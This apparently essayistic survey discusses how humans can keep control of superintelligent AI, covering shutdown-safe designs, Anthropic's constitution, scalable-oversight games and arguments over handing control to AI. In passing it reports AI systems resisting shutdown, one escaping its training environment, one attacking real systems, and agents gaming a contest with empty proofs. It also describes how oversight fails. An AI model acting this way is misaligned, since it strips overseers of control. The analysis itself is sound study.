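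Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences can change when somebody asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence to an AI that something may be badly wrong, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him, and that an AI may likewise fall well short of perfect alignment without being willing to cause a catastrophe after people have begged it not to.

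This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems alone predict disaster. But Thorstad's dog also depends on him for food, and people want a shutdown button partly in case an AI system turns out not to care what they want.

Thornley's own solution gives up one of the harmless-looking conditions, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often aren't complete. Somebody choosing between careers as a teacher and a musician may prefer neither, even if teaching paid an extra £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer teaching. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length.

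Suppose the fact-finding agent will discover 5 facts if people shut it down early and 50 if they don't. It can block the shutdown button, but it will then discover one fewer fact whether or not people press the button.

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 facts | 50 facts |
| Blocks the button | 4 facts | 49 facts |

An ordinary agent would give up one fact to block the button and make a long life more likely. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Blocking the button would leave it with fewer facts at either length, so it leaves the button alone. It can still work hard at finding facts, because it prefers more of them in a life of any given length.

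Some early evidence suggests that training can produce agents like this. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where a button changed how long the game lasted. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game and showed almost no preference between lengths.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent that doesn't care whether it stays in operation would be less useful. Even if pressing the button would give it time to collect a million more coins, it would be as likely to ignore the button as to press it. He compares this to a person who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Useful work often depends on staying in operation, so a company might not buy such an agent.

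Others worry that agents with incomplete preferences would make foolish trades. An agent with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues, with supporting theorems, that such agents need not choose this badly. An agent could avoid the loss by remembering what it had given up.

Thornley's safeguard has a more serious gap for a superintelligence that already ran the planet. People might want to take back control without switching the AI off, perhaps by leaving it in charge of only medical research. The AI would then expect to find fewer facts in a life of the same length, so it would have the usual reasons to resist. To use the safeguard, people would have to shut the AI down completely and start again with a new one, which would be very hard if the old one was keeping the hospitals running, like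 the power-grid AI.

### Obedience as the top layer

Another approach is to rank the machine's goals. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals. In order of priority, it should defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and do its task. The goals are weighted so that success on a lower one can't make up for failure on a higher one.

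If an agent can earn at most 1 point from its task but loses 100 for disobeying an order, it will lose at least 99 points by disobeying, however many paperclips it makes. This avoids Thorstad's "rapid swamping", in which two trillion paperclips outweighed human self-rule because each one added a little value and the total had no limit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for values that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh.

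Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the version of the off-switch game where the machine has private information. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and he puts an upper bound on how often small errors in learning the five goals could lead to a violation.

The main weakness is that somebody has to define the goals or train a system to recognise them. If the AI learned that "deferring" means getting a person to say yes, the top layer would reward it for persuading people to say yes. The proof shows that small errors have a limited effect, but a superintelligence might meet situations so unlike its training that the errors were large. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general method can determine in every case whether it will ever break the rules. Developers would also have to build systems with separate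 goals in a fixed order, whereas today's language models learn their knowledge, habits and values together.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In practice, developers mostly try to train good conduct into a model. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not pursue self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. Anthropic goes into much more detail in the constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training.

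Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to "broad safety", which mainly means not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. If safety conflicts with Claude's wider ethical views, safety should generally come first. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their reach or resist retraining.

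Anthropic wants Claude never to act against human oversight, mainly because its training methods are imperfect and Claude could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that this rules out acting against oversight even when doing so would be right. It accepts this drawback because nobody can yet check an AI's motives well enough to tell those cases from the ones where it would be wrong.

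Suppose an AI was equally sure in 100 cases that it should overrule people. It was right in 95 cases, gaining 10 points each time, and wrong in five, losing 1,000 points each time. Overruling people would lose about 40 points per case, although the AI was usually right. In the off-switch game, a machine that knew how often it was wrong could also conclude that it should defer. But under the constitution, Claude's commitment not to overrule people shouldn't depend on doubting its own judgement, so in principle the commitment should hold even when Claude has nothing left to learn.

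Anthropic considered training an AI to value only obedience, but worried that such a system would have nothing else to keep its behaviour decent if it ever rejected obedience. Anthropic's constitution therefore combines good values with a separate priority on safety, so that each can protect people if the other fails. This is a sensible precaution, but the same training produces both, so one mistake could damage them together.

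The results so far are mixed. In the main shutdown test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 always stopped when it could check who was asking. But a commitment not to do something helps only if the model recognises when it is doing it, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after explaining away the evidence that they were real.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could not be trusted because training produces motives too unlike human ones. Joseph Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, replies to this kind of argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). An AI with absolute power over the future might need values very close to ours, because small differences could grow into large ones. But he argues that an AI under human oversight can have strange motives and still be safe if it reliably rejects chances to seize power, much as a person can trust an accountant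 with odd tastes who will not steal.

Carlsmith's standard is much easier to meet, but an AI would have to meet it in situations that nobody could rehearse. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume in a mathematical model that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have worked in training. In some new situations, most of those sets would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible, because a person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar. Current AI systems do carry lessons over to new cases, which supports him. But a real chance to rule the planet would differ much more from training than an albino snake does from a garden snake, so those lessons might not carry over.

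### Whom it should obey

A perfectly corrigible superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever had the authority to correct it. If it obeyed every user, it would help criminals. If it obeyed only a president or the head of the company that built it, that person could rule everyone else.

Would-be dictators have always needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused an order that an army of obedient machines would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

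*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that the government went on to use widely, and if those systems helped to build their successors, the successors might inherit it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at planning, cyberattack or weapons design. None of these requires an AI to want power for itself, and an AI that obeyed orders perfectly would make the first easier.

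Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

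An AI that can refuse an order on these grounds has to make a political judgement, and it could be wrong. After a disputed election, two people may each sincerely claim to be president. Refusing also gives the AI some power over the result, since the side it refuses may have needed its help.

The constitution limits this power by allowing refusal but not resistance. If someone stole Claude, or if Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should not deceive people, escape or fight being shut down. An AI that follows this rule may refuse to take part in a coup but may not stage a countercoup, which makes its disobedience much safer. The officers in Moscow similarly helped end the coup by staying put.

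Passive refusal can fail if the people giving illegitimate orders can also retrain the AI. They could keep retraining it until it agreed to help, and the rule against resisting would prevent it from protecting its earlier values. Who may change the AI therefore matters at least as much as who may give it orders, and no one should be able to change it alone.

The rule also has a drawback if other AI systems are less scrupulous. A president might use a cheaper, fully obedient AI to cancel an election and arrest the opposition. A superintelligence following the rule would stand by, even if it could easily stop this, unless someone with legitimate authority asked it to help in time.

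## What people need in order to keep meaningful oversight

A corrigible AI would accept correction, but people would still have to notice that something was wrong and decide what to do about it. They need to know what the system is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, have time to act, and be able to stop it without unacceptable losses. Whoever gives the order also needs authority that other people accept. People can lose any of these even if the AI never resists them.

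Much of the thinking about meaningful oversight comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and argued that a soldier who fires whenever a computer prompts them to isn't really in control of the weapon. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in 2018. In their account, a system has to respond to the reasons people have for and against what it does, so a drone that kept flying towards its target after a school bus had parked beside it would not be under meaningful human control. At least one person who designs or uses the system must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

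Neither requirement means that a person must approve every action. A well-designed system might meet both with very few approvals, and approving every action might not be enough to meet either if the system is badly designed.

### Approving without judging

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with accurate instruments. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those with only the instruments noticed 97% of the same problems.

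Expertise only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

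Human reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Someone reviewing a very reliable AI is looking for errors that are even rarer than that.

The usual records of a reviewer's work can hide the problem. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer approves everything. Another reads carefully and rejects nine of the harmful proposals and 20 harmless ones.

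| | Approves everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99% | 97.9% |
| Harmless proposals approved | 100% | 98% |
| Harmful proposals approved | 100% | 10% |

The first reviewer makes the correct decision more often. But she is equally likely to approve a good proposal or a bad one, so her approval contains no information about a proposal's quality, and removing her would change only who gets the blame. The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that they shift blame in the same way. People mostly can't do the checking that the policies expect, but their presence makes faulty systems look acceptable.

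Airport scanners occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss. An AI company could plant bad proposals among the real ones in the same way. This would catch a reviewer who had stopped reading, but the planted proposals would contain only faults that people had thought of.

Another remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes leaving routine checks to machines and saving human effort for the rare decisions that later work depends on: "Agents propose; accountable humans dispose". That seems much better than having an engineer approve hundreds of drafts a shift. But it makes the sorting very important, because an AI that chose which decisions went to people would control what they saw, like the eunuchs who chose which reports reached the emperor.

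### Seeing everything and still being wrong

Outsiders often learn what an AI can do by testing the finished model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. The attack on Hugging Face began well before a pre-release test would have taken place. Apollo, a safety research group, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

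Even good access may reveal less than it used to. Apollo's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also finds it alarming that GPT-6 Astra has poor "monitorability", which means people have trouble following what it is doing from the outside. Ordinary faults can also limit what people see. Chin and colleagues mention measurements that are too coarse, or that arrive after the thing they measure has changed.

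Even with perfect information, people could misjudge what they saw. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators could see the whole board when the program made its 37th move, and some took it for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the best moves of the match. A human overseer with a veto might well have blocked it. Overseers would have to trust a superintelligence whenever they allowed something they didn't understand, but vetoing every such action would mean giving up most of what it could do for them.

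Judgement also gets weaker without practice. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that such a decline can be hard to notice, because a person's reviews may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves.

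### Weaker judges and stronger systems

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't have done. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Two AI systems that argue opposite sides of a question may also help human judges by exposing each other's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges who followed a debate between two models chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

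The wider plan, called scalable oversight, is to have weaker but trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side as the guard and the other trying to defeat it. They rated each side's skill on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then:

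chance that the guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9%. A model that is better in general may not be better at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, using ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. A 400-point gap there means that people prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. Their estimates for a gap of that size are:

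| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers work out which player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but at a gap of 400 points it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success falls in all four games as the gap widens, and a superintelligence would presumably be much more than 400 points ahead of any system that people had good reason to trust.

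The way scores changed with ability is somewhat encouraging. More capable judges judged debates better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Guards also gained more from extra ability than their opponents did in Mafia and Wargames. The exception was Backdoor Code, where attackers gained more because more capable models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. Designers might therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

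The percentages in the table already account for a further technique, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. The stronger model then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Suppose a task gives guards a 600-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on either side. People want to supervise an AI 600 points more capable than their trusted model. A single guard would have a 50% chance of success. In a chain of three, each guard faces an opponent only 200 points more capable, so it keeps a 400-point advantage and wins 91% of the time. All three have to win, so the chain has a 75% chance of success. A chain of ten would do worse, at about 65%, because each link is another chance to fail. If the task gave guards no initial advantage, a single guard would have a 3% chance and a chain of two only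 2%.

People would have to repeat this with each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the half-life of control, the time until the chance of still having it falls to 50%. If each round of oversight had a 10% chance of failing permanently, the half-life would be between six and seven rounds, or about 13 months if a new generation arrived every two months.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. Engels and colleagues used models that are now old and told them to act as villains (Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the war game). Pretending to escape from a company is much easier than actually escaping, and a person could often spot the hidden flaws in the programs. The estimates also assume an opponent that is trying to win, so they don't measure how likely a well-meaning AI is to slip out of control. Still, they are strong evidence against assuming that oversight will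 keep up just because the overseers are improving too.

### Time, and the price of stopping

In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The firm had all the authority it needed over the software, which was not intelligent, and staff could see that something was badly wrong. But they didn't know why, and their first attempt at a fix made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

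AI agents can go wrong faster than people can respond. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Several agents gave good warnings about the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. But the contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before anybody had read the complaints.

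People may also have time to stop a system and decide that they can't afford to. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, L the damage if it is real and people ignore it, and S the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worthwhile if:

q × L > S

Suppose an AI might cause £1 billion of damage unless people switch it off. If switching it off costs £10 million, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough to justify doing so, but if it costs £500 million, people need to be more than 50% sure that the damage would happen. So as a society comes to depend on an AI, as the country did in the power-grid example, it needs stronger evidence before it can sensibly switch the AI off. Such evidence may be harder to find if the system is more capable.

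The person who decides whether to stop an AI may also bear most of the losses from stopping and little of the harm from continuing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause is good evidence that a leading company can stop, at least for a while. But its rivals could keep going, and a company in a weaker position might have carried on.

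### Authority that others accept

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right, it couldn't enforce its decision over the objections of the employees it depended on. An order to shut down a profitable superintelligence could meet the same resistance from staff, investors and customers, even if the machine was ready to obey.

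Outside overseers have less to rely on. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed its access during a four-month safety pilot. This may leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users. An evaluator who is there by invitation can complain publicly about limited access but can't require the company to expand it.

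Authority over a superintelligence probably shouldn't belong to one person. Requiring several people to agree makes abuse harder but takes longer, so a rule that protects well against a coup may be too slow for a fast-moving accident. One way to ease this conflict is to let any one of several people stop the system but require many of them to agree to restart it.

### The proposals of late 2026

Most of the main proposals for keeping people in charge would help meet one or two of these conditions and assume that the others are already met.

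| Proposal | Mainly helps with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how far superintelligence exceeds people | Understanding | Nobody to enforce it |
| Keep aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones | Time to act | Telling which ones are aligned |
| Report how much AI research is automated | Knowing | Power to act on the reports |
| The bills before the US Congress | Authority | Reach outside the United States |
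| Don't build superintelligence | Understanding and time | Cost, and agreement between states |

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That is an unusual concession from a company building such systems, and the AlphaGo example supports their argument.

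They would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is sensible because overseers need that ability. Their suggested measure of progress, perplexity, is less convincing. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. This is useful for comparing models on the same text. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than a small version of GPT-3, so perplexity can't easily show how far superintelligence exceeds them.

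Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until somebody sets a limit, though it is a little harsh, since a limit tied to monitoring could be strict.

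The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to keep control of AI. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his plan, in which people use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would help with time, because the defenders would work as fast as the attackers. It would help less with understanding, because people would have to know which systems were aligned, and a misaligned system would have reason to pose as a defender. If people chose wrongly, they would put the most dangerous system in the lead. Barak thinks the present path leads quickly to loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

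Apollo makes a more modest proposal, that governments monitor the automation of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues expect the tasks that people still do in this research to become bottlenecks, which companies will be under pressure to automate. Mowshowitz describes a call for reports on how much of the work companies have automated. These reports would have to be frequent, because an annual report could miss a rapid change. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. Even monthly reports would only show a government that people were leaving the process, and the government would need other powers to keep them there.

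Proposals in the US Congress would supply some of those powers, though none was law in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but if Apollo is right about internal use, some of the worst risks would arise before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

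The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, so they would pay for more of the damage when they ignored an alarm. This may help oversight as much as the inspectors would, because it gives the people closest to the system a reason to stop it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and an American regulator can't switch off a Chinese data centre. The waits between model generations that Amodei has proposed would give overseers some time, but they would still need to understand the systems well enough to use it.

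Not building superintelligence would keep the gap between people and machines small enough for people to judge and correct what the machines did. Mowshowitz thinks every other plan either hands control to AI or is at least as likely to end badly. The Institute for Progress takes the risks of automated research seriously in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, but points out that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. States would also have to enforce a ban on one another for as long as anyone could break it. A ban would not help the radiologists, who followed bad advice from a system nowhere near superintelligent.

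OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ban than it first appears. If somebody enforced a limit at the point where people could no longer monitor what models did, companies would have to stop there until they had better methods. That point may be close, because GPT-6 Astra is already hard to monitor.

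## Whether people should hand over control on purpose

Limits on AI, inspections and waiting periods are ways for people to stay in charge. Some people who work on AI instead support an eventual handover, a deliberate human decision to give AI the final say over society's direction. In the autumn of 2026, supporters of a handover became known as handoverists.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes his definition from Scott Alexander, whose October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover" separates two views that critics often lump together. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if people suffer for it, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think people may do best with aligned AI systems in control. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

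Successionism is rare, but it has defenders. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Ginevra Davis, who describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Handoverists don't have to accept successionism.

### The case for handing over

The argument treats a state as a provider of services. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

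1. People need states for things such as safety, fair courts, roads and care when they are ill.
2. People are right to let a machine provide a service once it does so better than they can.
3. A godlike AI of proven benevolence would provide all these things better than any human government.
4. People would therefore serve their own interests by letting it govern.

According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, supporters often illustrate the second step with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about cars because they make millions of trips and people can count the crashes. But people could hand over control of the planet only once, so they would have no such statistics beforehand.

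Alexander distinguishes five versions of a handover, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and fraud and does little else. Kemalism was the founding ideology of modern Turkey, and the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of that ideology. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time it let civilians govern again within about three years, with a new constitution drafted under military rule.

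In the "God" version, people build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. They then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version.

Other people accept a handover mainly because they fear something worse. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that a handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. These figures are her impressions after three weeks of living in San Francisco.

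Forethought has published a different argument, based more on morality than on services. According to the article, AI could lock in "the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans", and it would be better to give control to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. The worry about lock-in is reasonable, because earlier generations were confidently wrong about slavery. But people who gave up control this way would be approving a ruler without knowing what it would come to believe. One of Forethought's readers objected that an AI that has never faced pain or extinction can't be trusted with moral reasoning, much as a person who has always lived in comfort may not understand what is at stake for others.

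### How AI 2040 would get there

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shows what a careful handover might involve. The group published it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Alexander rewrote some sections, though the group doesn't list him as an author. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the scenario year by year:

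- In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors check them, and everyone pauses new training runs.
- In 2030 research restarts, almost all of it in public. Governments steer it towards bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.
- By 2034 China has new data centres in Canada and the United States has them in Mongolia, where each country's rival can easily threaten them. A country that broke the deal would lose its own computers.
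- In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop making it more capable. AI systems from different lineages monitor one another while researchers work on alignment.
- In 2038 and 2039 alignment becomes a science, and people begin to trust AI systems.
- In 2040 regulators relax the rules. Institutions hand more and more over to AI, until people could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. A careful climb to superintelligence resumes.

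For ten years, the plan's main safeguard is that people can reverse what they have done. In the last step they give up that ability, including the off switch, around the time AI systems start becoming more capable again and before anyone has seen how a superintelligence behaves. The plan gives people far more time and evidence than a race would, but they would still be trusting that weaker systems will turn into something good.

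Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimates that an attempt at this plan would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of leading to a great future. For a race at nearly full speed, his figures are 25% and 10%. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, avoiding one under the plan would still leave only about a 58% chance of a great future, so Lifland evidently thinks a lot could go wrong besides misalignment. He stresses that he is not confident in the exact numbers. He and four of his co-authors put the chance that anyone carries out the plan at between 3% and 15%.

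### Proving that an AI is good

The third step of the argument depends on proof of benevolence, and Teslo asks how anyone could obtain it. A long record of good conduct is the obvious candidate. If an AI behaves well for n years without a single failure, and its chance of failing is the same every year, people can be 95% confident that:

yearly chance of failure < about 3 ÷ n

If an AI behaves well for 300 years, its yearly chance of failure is probably below 1%. Permanent power would require a much lower chance. To have a 90% chance of staying good for 1,000 years, an AI would need a yearly chance of failure of about 0.01%, and people would have to watch it for about 28,000 years to establish this from its record alone. Watching thousands of copies at once would save time only if they failed independently, but copies share the same faults. The record would also come from years when people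 could still switch the AI off, so it might not show how the AI would behave once they couldn't.

People would therefore need to understand an AI's goals well enough to predict its behaviour in situations it has never met. *AI 2040* assumes that they can learn to do this in about a decade, with a lot of help from AI. That may be possible, but nobody has done it yet, and people would need a way to check the AI's work.

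An AI could rule forever, so it should have to give much stronger proof that it is benevolent than human rulers do. Supporters of a handover can fairly point out that nobody proves human rulers are benevolent, and that voters let people they have never met command nuclear weapons. But human rulers grow old, lose elections and depend on followers who may desert them. General Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and Spain held free elections within two years of his death.

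### More than a service

Suppose a city of a million people is short of water, and the only suitable valley for a reservoir contains a village of 300. A superintelligence could design the dam, predict its effects and find every villager a better house. It might find a way to avoid flooding the valley. But if it couldn't, someone would have to decide whether 300 people must leave their homes so that a million others can have cheaper water. Governments make decisions like this all the time, and they are hard to describe as services to the people who lose out.

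Jack Despain Zhou, a writer who is not an AI specialist, starts from this conflict in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, and that no decision can satisfy them all. "A permanent peace" therefore "means permanent losers", who would be right to reject their loss of power. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that no single force deserves authority over everybody.

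This is a strong objection to an AI that is supposed to be "fully aligned" with humanity. It is weaker against one that is simply much fairer than existing governments, which aren't aligned with everyone either. But the villagers who lose to a human government can campaign, form alliances and try to win the next vote. Under a permanent AI government, they could only hope it changed its mind. The AI could let people vote on the reservoir and accept the result, but if it did that with every important question, people would have the final say and there would be no handover.

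The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that the main virtue of democracy is that it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, not that it finds the best ones. The service argument leaves this out. People who cannot remove a government that provides excellent services have no protection if those services get worse.

### Who could agree to it

Teslo also doubts that most of humanity would ever be asked. Recent polls suggest that Americans, at least, would refuse to hand over control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten respondents wanted AI to stay under human control. Respondents also had little confidence in either political party to manage AI, so their support for human control doesn't imply trust in the people in charge.

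The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies present as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives these results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

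Few of those surveyed have probably thought much about such a world, and their answers might change if AI cured their relatives' cancers. Still, they clearly opposed AI rule under several wordings of the question. Americans are also only about 4% of humanity. A handover would bind everyone equally, but in *AI 2040* Americans' yearly dividend from AI reaches about $1 million each by 2035, while people elsewhere get an average of $9,000.

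The circumstances of a vote would matter too. In 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in France, and a year later he asked the French whether they wanted him as emperor. According to the official count, 97% said yes. A vote held when AI already ran most institutions and wrote most of what people read would be similarly poor evidence of what people wanted. Pressure could also come from abroad. In another of the futures *AI 2040* describes, the United States tries to sabotage China's AI programme, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI and moving closer to war.

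Even a fair and unanimous vote would leave out everyone not yet born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and argued that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that constant renewal would make government unstable. Countries have mostly followed Madison, but nearly all of them let later generations amend what they inherit, which a permanent handover would not allow.

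John Stuart Mill thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up the freedom that makes their choices worth respecting. Supporters of a handover could answer that a benevolent AI, unlike a slave master, would work for the people it ruled. That difference is important, but Mill objected to giving up all later choices, and his objection applies even if the master is kind.

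### The dispute of November 2026

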